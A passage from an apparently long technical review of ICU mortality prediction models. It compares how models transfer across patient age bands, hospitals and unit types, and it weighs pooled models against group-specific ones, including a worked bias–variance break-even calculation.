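| Trained on | Tested on 20–45 | Tested on 46–65 | Tested on 66–85 | Tested on over 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–45 | – | 0.557 | 0.602 | 0.683 |
| 46–65 | 0.719 | – | 0.728 | 0.795 |
| 66–85 | 0.780 | 0.595 | – | 0.817 |
| Over 85 | 0.730 | 0.640 | 0.709 | – |

Here patients over 85 were the easiest to rank by risk of death, and those aged 46 to 65 were the hardest. Models trained on the youngest group again did worst on every target group.

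These figures are not precise to three decimal places. Ozyurt and colleagues averaged each one over ten training runs, which removes most of the chance variation from training but none of the variation from which patients were in the test set. The Amsterdam test set had 2,964 patients, of whom about 255 died. If each patient counts once, the figure for an age band with a quarter of those deaths has a standard error of about 0.04. In Boston it would be about 0.02. The drop in Boston from an average of 0.796 for the youngest target band to 0.688 for the oldest is probably real, but many of the smaller differences in Amsterdam may be due to chance.

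CLUDA raised the average AUROC from 0.750 to 0.773 in Boston and from 0.696 to 0.727 in Amsterdam. Ozyurt and colleagues also tested VRADA on the same moves between age groups. It averaged 0.745 in Boston, slightly below the unadapted network, and 0.705 in Amsterdam, slightly above it. In the respiratory failure study, VRADA had led logistic regression by 0.1, but that lead did not recur with more patients and a stronger unadapted model. The two studies used different patients and inputs, but the simplest explanation is that the earlier study's baselines were too weak.

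### Is a new age band harder than a new hospital?

Ozyurt and colleagues also moved networks between the two hospitals, from every age band in one to every age band in the other, so a change of age can be compared with a change of hospital. The table shows the AUROCs of the unadapted networks, averaged over the four target bands.

| Target hospital | Different age band, same hospital | Same age band, other hospital | Different age band, other hospital |
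|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.687 |
| Amsterdam | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.707 |

For patients in Boston, a network trained in Amsterdam on the same age band did worse than one trained in Boston on a different band. For patients in Amsterdam, a network trained in Boston on the same band did about as well as one trained in Amsterdam on a different band. When a network was moved to the other hospital, changing the age band as well lowered the average AUROC by only 0.012 in Boston and 0.002 in Amsterdam. By this measure, a change of age band harms performance no more than a change of hospital, and possibly less.

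The amount of training data could explain part of the result in Boston. The Amsterdam database has fewer than half as many stays, so networks trained there usually had less data. The best network for Amsterdam's patients aged 20 to 45 was trained on Boston's 46–65 band, a larger group of older patients, and scored 0.835. No network trained on an Amsterdam band scored above 0.780 on the same patients.

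The best source band in the other hospital matched the target's age in only three of eight cases, and picking a source at random would give two on average. If age were the main obstacle, the matching band would usually be best. Matching helped most for Boston's patients over 85, on whom Amsterdam's over-85 band scored 0.697 and its other bands at most 0.622. But for Amsterdam's patients over 85, the best Boston source was the 66–85 band, which scored 0.782 against 0.758 for the matching band. These over-85 results are the closest the paper comes to testing group-specific models for the very old, and they do not consistently support the fourth premise.

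Ozyurt and colleagues did report the missing comparison for hospitals, using patients of all ages. On Boston patients, a network trained in Boston scored 0.831 and one trained in Amsterdam scored 0.774. On Amsterdam patients, the network trained in Amsterdam scored 0.721 and the one trained in Boston scored 0.709. The network from the other hospital therefore scored 0.057 lower in Boston and 0.012 lower in Amsterdam.

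Comparing the 0.831 with the average of 0.750 for transferred networks in the Boston age bands would overstate the performance lost in transfer, because the 0.831 also counts pairs of patients from different age bands, which are often easy to rank.

### Leaving one age band out

Zhang, Ragab and Foo (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Selective Consistency Regularization for Time Series Classification*, predicted death in hospital from 11 vital signs from the first 24 hours of stays in MIMIC-III. They trained on three age bands together and tested on the fourth. This is closer to a practical problem than moving a model from one band to another, because a developer usually has patients of many ages and may have too few from one age group.

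The researchers compared ordinary training, which pools the three source bands and minimizes the average error, with six methods meant to help a model generalize to unseen groups. Their own method, one of the six, encourages similar predictions for patients with the same outcome in age bands that resemble each other.

| Band left out of training | Ordinary training | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 20–45 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
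| 46–65 | 0.780 | 0.781 |
| 66–85 | 0.774 | 0.775 |
| Over 85 | 0.731 | 0.744 |
| Average | 0.784 | 0.791 |

In MIMIC-III, the AUROC falls steadily with age, as it did in the more recent MIMIC-IV. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both datasets come from the same Boston hospital and may share some patients.

None of the six methods raised the average by more than 0.007, and one lowered it slightly. The gains may be small because ordinary training already comes close to the best possible result for an unseen band, in which case the second premise is nearly false for this design. Or the methods may be unable to remove a loss that training on records from the missing band would remove. Zhang, Ragab and Foo would have needed to test a fifth model, trained on all four bands, on the same patients to tell which explanation is right.

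They also measured calibration, unlike the other two papers on age bands. Their method reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 7.6% to 6.4%. However, they had discarded survivors until deaths made up half of the data, so the result describes an artificial population. A hospital would have to correct the predicted risks for its real death rate before using them.

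### Under 60 and over 60

Yu and colleagues divided MIMIC-III patients into 7,387 under 60 and 13,752 aged 60 or over, and separately into women and men. For each target group they trained one logistic regression on that group, one on the opposite group and one on all patients, then tested all three on the same held-out patients, a comparison the other studies lack. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours. Their 714 inputs were six statistics, such as the minimum and the number of measurements, for each of 17 clinical variables in each of seven periods within those 48 hours.

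The paper plots the AUROCs for age but discusses only those for sex. Among women, the pooled model was best, and a model trained on men (AUROC 0.799) slightly beat one trained on women. Among men, the model trained on men alone was best. The fourth premise was therefore false for one group and true for the other in the same data. There were 11,629 men and 9,510 women, which suggests that a group needs enough patients of its own before a separate model outperforms a pooled one.

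The paper's adaptation results include moves between age groups. Yu and colleagues re-estimated the source model's weights on the target group, with a penalty for moving far from their starting values. The adapted model beat both the transferred model and the group-specific one in nearly all of 12 tests, which covered four moves between groups and three prediction tasks. This suggests that separate models for patients under and over 60 are not the best available, since borrowing weights from the other group can improve them.

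Some of the apparent difference between patient groups may, however, come from overfitting to the source group, which better training on that group would remove. The researchers had removed the usual penalty on large weights from their logistic regressions, which makes overfitting more likely with 714 inputs. When they added training records with small changes chosen to make the model's errors as large as possible, the men's model improved from 0.799 to 0.828 on women, without using any records from women. They note that in logistic regression, training on such records is equivalent to a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

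The same overfitting hurts group-specific models most, because they are trained on the fewest patients. The adapted models' advantage over models trained on one group might shrink if every model had a well-chosen regularization penalty.

### Why very old patients can be harder to rank

In both Boston experiments, the AUROC was lowest for patients over 85. A model trained without such patients may have the wrong weights for them, but even a correct model could have a lower AUROC in this group.

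First, very old patients may have more similar risks of death than younger patients. A unit's young patients include many who are almost certain to survive, such as people recovering from a drug overdose, and a few who are extremely ill, so they are easy to rank. At 88, even a patient with mild readings is at some risk, so fewer patients are at very low risk. Age also stops being useful for ranking patients within a narrow age band. For example, SAPS II gives 18 points to everyone aged 80 or over.

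The second reason is frailty, a loss of physical reserve that makes it hard to recover from an illness or operation. Frailty varies widely among people of the same age, and the vital signs and blood tests in these experiments do not measure it directly. Suppose half of a unit's young patients have mild readings and a 5% risk of death, and the other half have severe readings and a 40% risk. A model that uses these readings has an AUROC of 0.75.

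Now suppose that half of the unit's old patients at each level are frail:

| Readings | Risk if robust | Risk if frail | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Severe | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Without frailty as an input, a model can at best predict 20% for every old patient with mild readings and 50% for every one with severe readings. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is only 0.66. Training a separate model on a million old patients would not raise it, because the inputs would be the same. If staff recorded frailty and the model used it, the AUROC would rise to 0.73. A pooled model could use this input just as well as a group-specific one.

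The third reason is that doctors, patients and families sometimes decide to limit treatment, for example by ruling out a ventilator or dialysis, and they do this more often when the patient is very old. Two patients with the same readings may then have very different chances of survival, because one will receive every available treatment and the other will not. A model that has learned that patients without a ventilator are usually less ill will give a low risk to a patient who is dying without one because of such a decision.

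Records of these decisions can be very informative. In the Atlanta study of children, the code for a do-not-resuscitate order was the second most important input. But a model that includes them partly repeats a judgement the doctors have already made, which is little help to someone who wants an independent estimate. It can also make a unit's deaths look expected merely because staff had stopped treating the patients.

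Unrecorded frailty and treatment limits can also affect calibration. A model trained mostly on younger adults that uses only physiological readings will tend to predict too few deaths among the very old. SAPS II had this problem in France even though it includes age, which supports the third premise for simple formulas. But the French researchers corrected the error by adding variables, without building a separate score for old patients.

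In Amsterdam, the transferred networks had an average AUROC of 0.765 on patients over 85, the highest of the four age bands, so a low AUROC in the very old is not inevitable. One possible reason is which patients were admitted. Most admissions in the Amsterdam database were surgical, and a hospital that admits very old people to intensive care mainly after planned operations will have many who recover quickly and a few who do very badly. The small number of deaths in that band could also explain part of the result. A hospital therefore cannot infer from figures published in Boston how well a model ranks its own oldest patients, and has to test the model on them.

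## Differences between types of intensive care unit

Researchers also divide ICU patients by type of unit. This division is less natural than age because each hospital decides how to organize its wards, but unlike age, it roughly indicates why a patient is in intensive care. There is strong evidence that units differ, but the evidence that each unit needs its own model comes mostly from one small experiment, whose figures support a weaker conclusion than the published one.

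### Four kinds of patient in one dataset

*Dynamic Prediction of ICU Mortality Risk Using Domain Adaptation* (Alves, Laender and colleagues, 2019) describes that experiment, which used 4,000 stays from the PhysioNet 2012 data. The measurements below are averages over the first 48 hours.

| | Cardiac surgery | Coronary care | Medical | Surgical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 874 | 577 | 1,481 | 1,067 |
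| Died in hospital | 4.9% | 14.0% | 18.6% | 14.5% |
| Share of all deaths | 7.8% | 14.6% | 49.6% | 28.0% |
| Age | 67.9 | 69.2 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| Oxygen in the air breathed | 91% | 82% | 72% | 72% |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 295 | 182 | 148 | 188 |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.6 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| Troponin T (µg/L) | 1.51 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.04 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.12 |
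| Heart rate | 85 | 84 | 96 | 88 |

Heart surgery explains most of the unusual figures in the cardiac surgery column. In many of these operations, a heart-lung machine pumps and oxygenates the blood while the heart is stopped. Surgeons often cool the patient to reduce the body's need for oxygen, and some patients are still cold when they reach the ICU. Patients also arrive asleep and on a ventilator, as planned. The ventilator supplies oxygen-rich air to mostly healthy lungs, so the oxygen pressure in the blood rises to about three times that of a healthy person breathing ordinary air. A patient with severe pneumonia may have a low oxygen pressure on the same ventilator setting.

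Staff expect cardiac surgery patients to recover quickly. Wong, Cheng and colleagues, in *Risk Factors of Delayed Extubation, Prolonged Length of Stay*, studied bypass patients whose anaesthetic was chosen so that they could wake early. They defined delayed extubation as removal of the breathing tube after more than 10 hours, and a prolonged ICU stay as one of more than 48 hours. PhysioNet 2012 includes only stays of at least 48 hours, so by this standard all its cardiac surgery patients had prolonged stays. A model trained on them has not learned from typical patients, who leave the ICU sooner.

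The same reading can have different causes in different units. In coronary care, a high troponin level usually means a heart attack, often the reason for admission. After heart surgery, some of the troponin comes from the operation itself. A low temperature may result from deliberate cooling in a surgical patient and from overwhelming infection in a medical one. A model whose inputs include neither the unit nor the reason for admission will be subject to concept shift.

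Some of these averages may be misleading. Average blood pH in the coronary unit is 7.84, a level that patients rarely survive, but the middle half of patients lie between 7.31 and 7.43, so a few mistyped values probably raised the average. In the cardiac surgery unit, the average temperature is near the bottom of the range for the middle half of patients (35.5 to 36.6 °C), so a few very low readings, real or mistaken, pull it down.

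Units also differ in what they measure. Alves and colleagues found that the cardiac surgery unit measured carbon dioxide in arterial blood much more often than the other units, and that the coronary unit did the same for troponin T. *Length of Stay prediction for Hospital Management using Domain Adaptation* (Wamba Momo, Moorosi and colleagues, 2023) reports how many variables were recorded at least twice in the first day for at least 30% of a unit's patients. In MIMIC-IV there were 38 in the cardiovascular unit, 29 in the medical unit and 20 in the neurological step-down unit. In eICU there were 35 in cardiac surgery units and 24 in medical units.

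All of this supports the premise that groups differ, in inputs, death rates and measurement.

### How adult scores treat the units

The designers of older scores, including SAPS II, excluded heart patients. *A comparative study of four intensive care outcome prediction models* explains that cardiac surgery patients are usually excluded because the effects of the heart-lung machine are temporary and because devices such as ventilators and balloon pumps can mask the patient's own condition. Hospitals have still used the scores on these patients.

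Newer scores mostly account for the reason for admission, which describes the patient more directly than the unit's name. They differ in how finely they divide it, according to Keegan, Gajic and Afessa (2011), in *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit*:

| Score | Reasons for admission | AUROC in its original study |
|---|---|---|
| APACHE IV | 116 | 0.88 |
| SAPS 3 | 10 | 0.85 |
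| MPM₀ III | 5 | 0.82 |

The scores with more reasons ranked patients better, but the longer list of reasons may not be the cause, because those scores also used more physiological measurements and each study had different patients.

*Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) tested the model's calibration separately for each of the 116 admission diagnoses. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was not significantly different from 1 for 90% of them, which is a good result for a largely shared model. However, about twelve diagnoses did show a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about six. The test set (40% of 110,558 admissions) also averaged only about 380 admissions per diagnosis, too few to reveal a moderate error in a diagnosis with few deaths.

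Bypass surgery patients are the exception to the shared model, because APACHE IV gives them their own equation with some extra clinical variables. Kramer and Zimmerman (2008) review this and related models in *Predicting outcomes for cardiac surgery patients after intensive care unit admission*. They warn that a good model needs very large numbers of cardiac surgery patients because few of them die, and that the equations are not meant for predicting an individual patient's outcome. The bypass equation is therefore specific to one type of patient but pools data from dozens of hospitals, since a single unit could not have supplied enough patients to build it.

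### Does the separate equation help?

*Mortality prediction by SOFA score in ICU-patients after cardiac surgery* (Schoe, Bakhshi-Raiez and colleagues, 2020) applied several scores to 36,632 patients in 12 Dutch centres. About two thirds had bypass surgery, alone or with a valve operation, and 2.2% of all patients died in hospital.

| Score | Developed with cardiac surgery patients? | Average predicted risk | AUROC |
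|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IV | Yes | about 3% | 0.851 |
| SAPS II | No | 12.8% | 0.850 |
| APACHE II | No | 7.6% | 0.830 |
| MPM₂₄ II | No | 13.5% | 0.801 |

SAPS II predicted nearly six times as many deaths as occurred among the heart surgery patients, but it ranked them by risk as well as APACHE IV did, and slightly better for death in the ICU (AUROC 0.919 against 0.906). Ventilation and sedation raise the scores of almost all these patients, so they distort the size of the predicted risks much more than the patients' ranking.

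This is one of the clearest tests of a transferred model in intensive care, with about 800 deaths. The results suggest that transferred models become less well calibrated but still rank patients by risk about as well. APACHE IV's predictions were much closer to the observed death rate, so including these patients in its development helped.

Schoe and colleagues then re-estimated the intercept and slope of each score on the Dutch patients. Calibration for hospital death was still poor by a standard test, mostly because of errors in high-risk patients. However, with 36,632 patients, the test will detect even small errors. SAPS II also did no worse on the test than APACHE IV. A hospital using SAPS II after heart surgery would therefore benefit greatly from recalibrating it, and on this evidence has little reason to replace it.

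Raschke, Gerkin and colleagues (2018), in *The Explained Variance and Discriminant Accuracy of APACHE IVa Severity Scoring*, tested an updated version of APACHE IV on 66,821 patients from 17 American hospitals. For death in the ICU, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.74 among bypass patients. The AUROC was also significantly lower in patients with sepsis or gastrointestinal bleeding and in those on ventilators. As a benchmark for unacceptable performance, they built a score from two variables, age and whether the patient was on a ventilator, which reached 0.77 in the whole population.

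Raschke and colleagues conclude that a general score may not support fair comparisons of care in groups such as bypass patients. But the two-variable score's benchmark of 0.77 comes from all ICU patients, among whom ventilation separates the very ill from the rest. Nearly all bypass patients start on a ventilator, so the two-variable score would probably do far worse among them. A fair comparison would test both models on the same bypass patients, but Raschke and colleagues did not report one.

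Patients who have all had the same planned operation are also hard to rank, because their risks are similar. The Dutch group included emergency operations and surgery on the aorta, which spread the risks more widely and may explain much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.74. The American figure is also imprecise, because bypass patients were 3.8% of that group, about 2,500 people. If 2% of them died, the AUROC has a margin of about ±0.08. The low figure is still evidence that APACHE ranks these patients poorly, but it does little to show whether a separate model would rank them better, because APACHE was already using one.

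### The experiment by Alves and colleagues

Alves and colleagues aimed to show that models adapted to each type of unit predict death better than one model for all units. They used 37 measurements from the first 48 hours, together with age, sex, height and weight. They converted the measurements to hourly values and filled gaps by copying the nearest value forwards or backwards in time. If staff never measured a variable, the researchers entered zero, which they describe as roughly the average. But they also write that they scaled every variable from 0 to 1, which would make zero the lowest value. In that case, they gave the network the lowest troponin value in the data for every patient who had no troponin test, and the number of such patients varied by unit.

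The network processes the record in three stages.

1. A convolutional layer of 64 filters slides along the stay. Each filter looks at five consecutive hours of all the variables and can learn to respond to a local pattern, such as heart rate and temperature rising together. A pooling step keeps only the strongest response in every four steps, which shortens the 48 hours to about a dozen steps.
2. An LSTM layer, a recurrent network with 70 units, reads these steps in order and carries a memory from one to the next, so it can distinguish a low heart rate that stayed low from one that later shot up.
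3. A final, fully connected layer turns the result into a probability of death.

Alves and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the patients into five parts and testing on a different part in each of five runs. In each run, they used 64% of the patients to train the network, 16% to tune the settings and decide when to stop training, and 20% to test it. The published figures are averages of the five runs.

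The adapted models started from a network trained on the other three units, whose weights the researchers then adjusted on patients from the target unit. They compared it with the same network trained only on the target unit and with the same network trained on all four. They also tested simpler classifiers and two networks that Che and colleagues had published in 2015 and 2018. These are the AUROCs:

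| Model | Cardiac surgery | Coronary care | Medical | Surgical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.629 | 0.601 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.564 |
| Random forest | 0.610 | 0.578 | 0.587 | 0.623 | 0.599 |
| Unit-specific network | 0.821 | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.759 |
| Pooled network | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.737 | 0.801 | 0.812 |
| Pooled network, unit as an input | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
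| Che and colleagues' 2018 network | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Adapted network | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.782 | 0.827 | 0.836 |

Alves and colleagues do not explain the label of the fourth row, but the row evidently shows the pooled network without unit type as an input. Adding this input raised the average by 0.008, and most of the gain was in the medical unit.

The pooled network beat the unit-specific one in every unit, by 0.035 to 0.085. This is direct evidence against the premise that group-specific models do better than pooled ones, at least for this kind of network and this amount of data. The network has about 50,000 weights, and in the cardiac surgery unit each run had about 27 deaths from which to set them. A logistic regression with a few well-chosen variables might have been a stronger unit-specific model, so the result does not rule out group-specific models in general.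 *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) reports a similar pattern between hospitals, where a model trained on a hospital's own patients needed a large sample to perform nearly as well as one trained on pooled data from elsewhere.

### How much did adaptation add?

The adapted network's average of 0.836 is higher than the pooled network's 0.820, and Alves and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn a specific model for each type of unit than a single model for all. But 0.836 is not the score of any one method. They tried five ways of adjusting the network to the target unit, which differ in which layers the new data can change:

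- A1 adjusts all layers.
- A2 keeps the convolutional layer fixed and adjusts the rest.
- A3 keeps the convolutional and LSTM layers fixed and adjusts only the final layer.
- A4 is like A2, but the adjustable layers start again from random weights.
- A5 is like A3, but the final layer starts again from random weights.

| Variant | Cardiac surgery | Coronary care | Medical | Surgical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
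| A1 | 0.852 | **0.848** | 0.754 | 0.822 | 0.819 |
| A2 | **0.885** | 0.812 | 0.763 | **0.827** | 0.822 |
| A3 | 0.829 | 0.807 | **0.782** | 0.808 | 0.806 |
| A4 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| A5 | 0.858 | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.788 | 0.791 |

The 0.836 is the average of the best result for each unit. The best single variant, A2, averages 0.822, only 0.002 above the pooled network that is given the unit and 0.001 below Che and colleagues' network. Alves and colleagues do not describe Che's network as adapted to any unit. Three of the five variants scored more than 0.01 below the pooled network.

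Choosing a different variant for each unit would be legitimate if the choice were based on the validation patients. The paper uses validation loss to choose models, but the reported winner also has the highest test score in all four units, which suggests that it was chosen by test score. The highest of five noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose that the five variants are equally good, that each score has the standard error given by Hanley and McNeil's formula for the unit's number of deaths, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the variants are tested on the same patients. Taking the best of five in each unit would then raise the average by about 0.013, compared with a gap of 0.015 between the adapted and pooled networks.

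The number of adjusted layers that worked best in each unit also looks like chance. Coronary care, with 577 patients, did best with every layer adjusted, while the medical unit, with 1,481, did best with only the final layer adjusted. One would expect the reverse, because a smaller unit has fewer patients from whom to learn new weights. Alves and colleagues offer medical explanations, for example that specific patterns over time matter in the surgical unit, but the differences are too small to support them.

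Alves and colleagues make their strongest claim for cardiac surgery, where they call an AUROC of 0.88 excellent. That unit had about 43 deaths among 874 patients, so each test set had only eight or nine. Even with all 43 counted together, the margin of error on the AUROC is about ±0.07. The adapted network's AUROC was 0.009 higher than the pooled network's, which is less than half the standard error of such a difference. Alves and colleagues report that adaptation significantly improved every unit except coronary care, yet the gain in coronary care was 0.011, larger than in cardiac surgery. Their significance test compares scores from five runs whose training sets overlap heavily, and such a test tends to find too many differences significant.

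The adapted average is 0.832 in the text but 0.836 in the table, and the best variant for coronary care is A2 in the text but A1 in the table. Neither error changes the conclusion much, but accuracy matters when the gap is only 0.015.

The comparison with simpler classifiers is even weaker evidence about adaptation. The logistic regression scored 0.510 among medical patients, barely better than chance, which is implausibly low for first-day blood tests and vital signs. SAPS II, also a logistic regression, reached 0.850 in the Dutch cardiac surgery patients, compared with 0.629 for Alves and colleagues' logistic regression. Yu and colleagues' logistic regressions scored about 0.80 on patients from the same Boston hospital that supplied the PhysioNet data. Alves and colleagues do not say how they formatted the 48 hours of data for the simpler classifiers. Using raw hourly values without summaries,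 such as the lowest blood pressure, could explain the poor results.

They also report gains of 4 to 8% when predicting from only the first 5 to 20 hours. They compare their model with one of Che and colleagues' networks, not with the pooled version of their own, so the gains may come from their network's design. Copying later values backwards into empty hours may also have given the early predictions information that staff would not yet have had.

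Alves and colleagues state that a model learned from one group of patients is likely to fail on another, but they never trained a network on three units and tested it on the fourth without changing it, so their experiment does not show whether transferred models lose accuracy. They also did not measure calibration, which is probably the first thing to go wrong when death rates range from 4.9% to 18.6%.

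### The same question with eight times as many patients

Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018), in *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, studied 32,686 adults in five units of MIMIC-III. They counted a patient as having died if the patient died in hospital or staff recorded an order not to resuscitate or to give comfort care only. The outcome occurred in 2.0% of the cardiac surgery patients and 9.8% of the medical ones. Their pooled network was a single LSTM for all patients. The alternative shared the LSTM but gave each unit its own final layers, which only that unit's patients trained. With 24 hours of data, and counting only outcomes from hour 36 onwards, the AUROCs were:

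| Unit | Patients | Pooled | Shared network, separate final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | 4,905 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| Cardiac surgery | 6,969 | 0.849 | 0.867 |
| Medical | 11,395 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| Surgical | 5,178 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Trauma surgical | 4,239 | 0.846 | 0.869 |
| Average | | 0.842 | 0.857 |

Separate final layers helped in four of the five units. With 48 hours of data and outcomes from hour 72 onwards, however, the pooled network did better, averaging 0.859 against 0.839 for the network with separate layers. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the unit a patient was first admitted to describes them less well as the stay goes on and treatment begins to matter more. Chance could also explain the reversal, since the gain from separate layers at 24 hours is about 1.7 standard errors by Hanley and McNeil's formula, again with a correlation of 0.8.

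The paper's significance tests can't answer this question. Suresh and colleagues resampled the test patients 100 times and checked whether one model consistently beat the other. With enough resamples, any difference, however small, will be significant in such a test. In coronary care, the difference between scores of 0.862 and 0.861 was significant.

The pooled network also had no information about the patient's unit, which was built into the alternative. In the experiment by Alves and colleagues, adding the unit as an input closed a third of the gap between the pooled and adapted networks, and it might do the same here. In any case, the alternative's practical gain was small. With the alarm threshold set to catch 80% of deaths, 23.3% of its alarms were correct, compared with 23.1% of the pooled network's.

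Suresh and colleagues trained a fully separate model for each group. These models performed significantly worse in every case, so they did not report the figures. Their units were five to eight times as large as the corresponding ones in PhysioNet, but the result was the same.

They also tried replacing the units with three groups that an algorithm found in the first day's measurements. Rates of the outcome in these groups ranged from 1.7% to 12.4%. Separate final layers for the groups gave an overall AUROC of 0.858, against 0.866 for layers based on units. Units may have the advantage because they reflect the reason for admission, which the first day's vital signs and blood tests do not fully reveal.

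Wamba Momo and colleagues used 110,079 stays in eICU and 60,492 in MIMIC-IV to predict length of stay rather than death. They trained a network on one type of unit and used its weights as the starting point for the others. Because units record different variables, they copied only the weights for variables that both units recorded. Accuracy improved by 1 to 5% in some units. They favor the method partly because a unit head can often get permission to use one unit's records sooner than the whole hospital's. Copying the weights lets a unit use what the network learned from another unit's patients without needing their records.

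## One pooled model or one for each group

The case for separate models usually begins with a transfer test, in which researchers train a model on group A, apply it to group B and find that performance drops. But a hospital that treats both groups has no reason to leave B out of the training data, so it needs to know whether a model trained on both groups does worse on B than a model trained on B alone. The transfer test addresses the second premise of the case against pooled models, and the hospital's question concerns the third and fourth.

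Researchers often cite evidence about how a model trained on one group performs on another as if it were evidence about models trained on all groups together. Alves and colleagues justified their unit-specific approach by stating that a model learned from one group is likely to fail on another, yet their pooled network beat their unit-specific networks in all four units. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025) warn in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* that pooling may introduce bias because the mechanisms of disease differ between diagnoses. They infer directly from the differences between groups that pooled models lose accuracy.

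### How well transfer predicts pooling

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested both transfer and pooling on the 12 eICU hospitals with the most patients for a mortality task, using 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing. For each pair of hospitals, they calculated how the AUROC of a logistic regression at hospital B changed when it was trained on A's patients instead of B's, and how it changed when it was trained on both. The correlation between the two changes was 0.47, so the change from transfer accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the change from pooling (r² = 0.22).

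Compared with training on a hospital's own patients, training on another hospital's patients lowered the AUROC by 0.04 at one hospital and raised it by 0.06 at a second. Only 1.9% of patients died at the second hospital, against 5 to 10% elsewhere, so its 1,500 training stays contained about 28 deaths, while the same number from another hospital contained 75 to 150.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the usual evidence that groups differ predicts a loss on transfer. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the hospitals, and the death rate of male patients from 1.6% to 9.8%. Neither the hospitals' mix of age, sex and race nor their death rates correlated significantly with the loss. This counts against inferring a loss on transfer from such differences.

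How well a model transfers between age groups can also depend on the direction. In *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues trained networks to fill in hidden values in records of four vital signs. A network trained on children at a Delhi hospital filled in adults' hidden values with a median accuracy of 0.87, the same as a network trained on adults. The adult network reached only 0.74 on children. These results support the second premise for models moved from adults to children and count against it for models moved from children to adults, though the task was not to predict death. The study did not test pooling, since neither network learned from both age groups.

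### The break-even difference

A pooled model is biased for a group in which the predictors relate to mortality differently than they do in other patients. A model fitted only to that group avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisy if the group is small. For a single coefficient, one can calculate the group size at which the two errors are equal.

Let β_A and β_B be the true effects of one input, such as heart rate, on the log-odds of death in a large group A and a small group B, and let Δ be the difference between them. A coefficient estimated from n patients has a standard error of about s/√n, where s is a per-patient scale. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. For group B, a separate fit has no bias, so

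error of separate fit = s² / n_B

If the input is equally spread in both groups, a pooled fit estimates a weighted average of β_A and β_B. The weight on A is w = n_A / (n_A + n_B), and the estimate is therefore off by wΔ for group B:

error of pooled fit = w²Δ² + s² / (n_A + n_B)

Setting the two errors equal and solving for Δ gives

Δ = s × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

Suppose group A has 10,000 patients, group B has 400 and s is 2. With separate fits, the standard error is 2/√10,000 = 0.02 in group A and 2/√400 = 0.1 in group B. The break-even difference is 2 × √(0.0001 + 0.0025) = 0.102, so separate fitting does better only if the true coefficients differ by more than about 0.10. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of the coefficient for group B.

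| True difference | Pooled fit | Separate fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.100 |

If heart rate is measured in standard deviations, a coefficient difference of 0.10 is modest: a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of death by a factor 1.11 times as large in one group as in the other. The break-even value equals the standard error of the difference between the two separately fitted coefficients, so a hospital testing at the 5% significance level would detect a true difference of this size only about one time in six.

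The scale s is 2 when half the patients die. For rarer outcomes, it is roughly 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the death rate. At a 5% death rate, s would be 4.6, group B would have only 20 deaths, and the break-even difference, the true difference above which a separate fit is worthwhile, would rise to 0.23.

With many inputs, the errors add up across coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated, separate fitting has a smaller total error when the sum of the squared differences exceeds the number of inputs times s²(1/n_A + 1/n_B). If a model has 20 inputs and two of them have coefficients that differ by 0.3 between the groups, three times the break-even value for one input, the sum of squares is 0.18. The threshold is 20 × 0.0104 = 0.208, so the pooled model still has the smaller error. A model that shared the other 18 coefficients and fitted only those two separately would have a total squared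 error of 0.027, against 0.174 for the pooled model and 0.200 for the separate one, but it is difficult to know which two to choose.

By the same arithmetic, poor transfer from group A to group B doesn't always mean that a pooled model will be biased for B. For group B, a model trained on A alone is off by Δ, and a pooled model with a single shared coefficient is off by wΔ. In the example w is 0.96, so the pooled model is almost as biased for B as the transferred one. If the groups were equal in size, pooling would halve the bias. If the pooled model could give each group its own coefficient, the bias would vanish, however large Δ was.

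### Including the group as an input

Let g be 1 for patients in group B and 0 for patients in group A. A pooled logistic regression can then take the form

log-odds of death = α + βx + γg + δgx

For group A this reduces to α + βx, and for group B to (α + γ) + (β + δ)x. The four weights can reproduce any pair of separate models, so with unlimited data the pooled model cannot do worse than the separate ones. A large enough neural network or set of decision trees with the group as an input has the same property.

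Fitting the equation without a penalty on large weights gives exactly the two separate models, including the noise in group B. Pooling helps only if something, usually a penalty, keeps δ near zero until there is enough data to justify a difference. The developer normally sets the penalty's strength to minimize the average error over all patients, 3.8% of whom are in group B. A setting that suits the 10,000 patients in A may suppress real differences in B.

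Other parts of training favour the large group in the same way. Developers usually stop training a network when its average loss on held-out patients no longer falls. If the loss per patient is similar in both groups, a 5% drop in group B's loss lowers the average by 0.2%, which is easy to miss. A decision tree limited to three successive splits has two left after it splits on the group.

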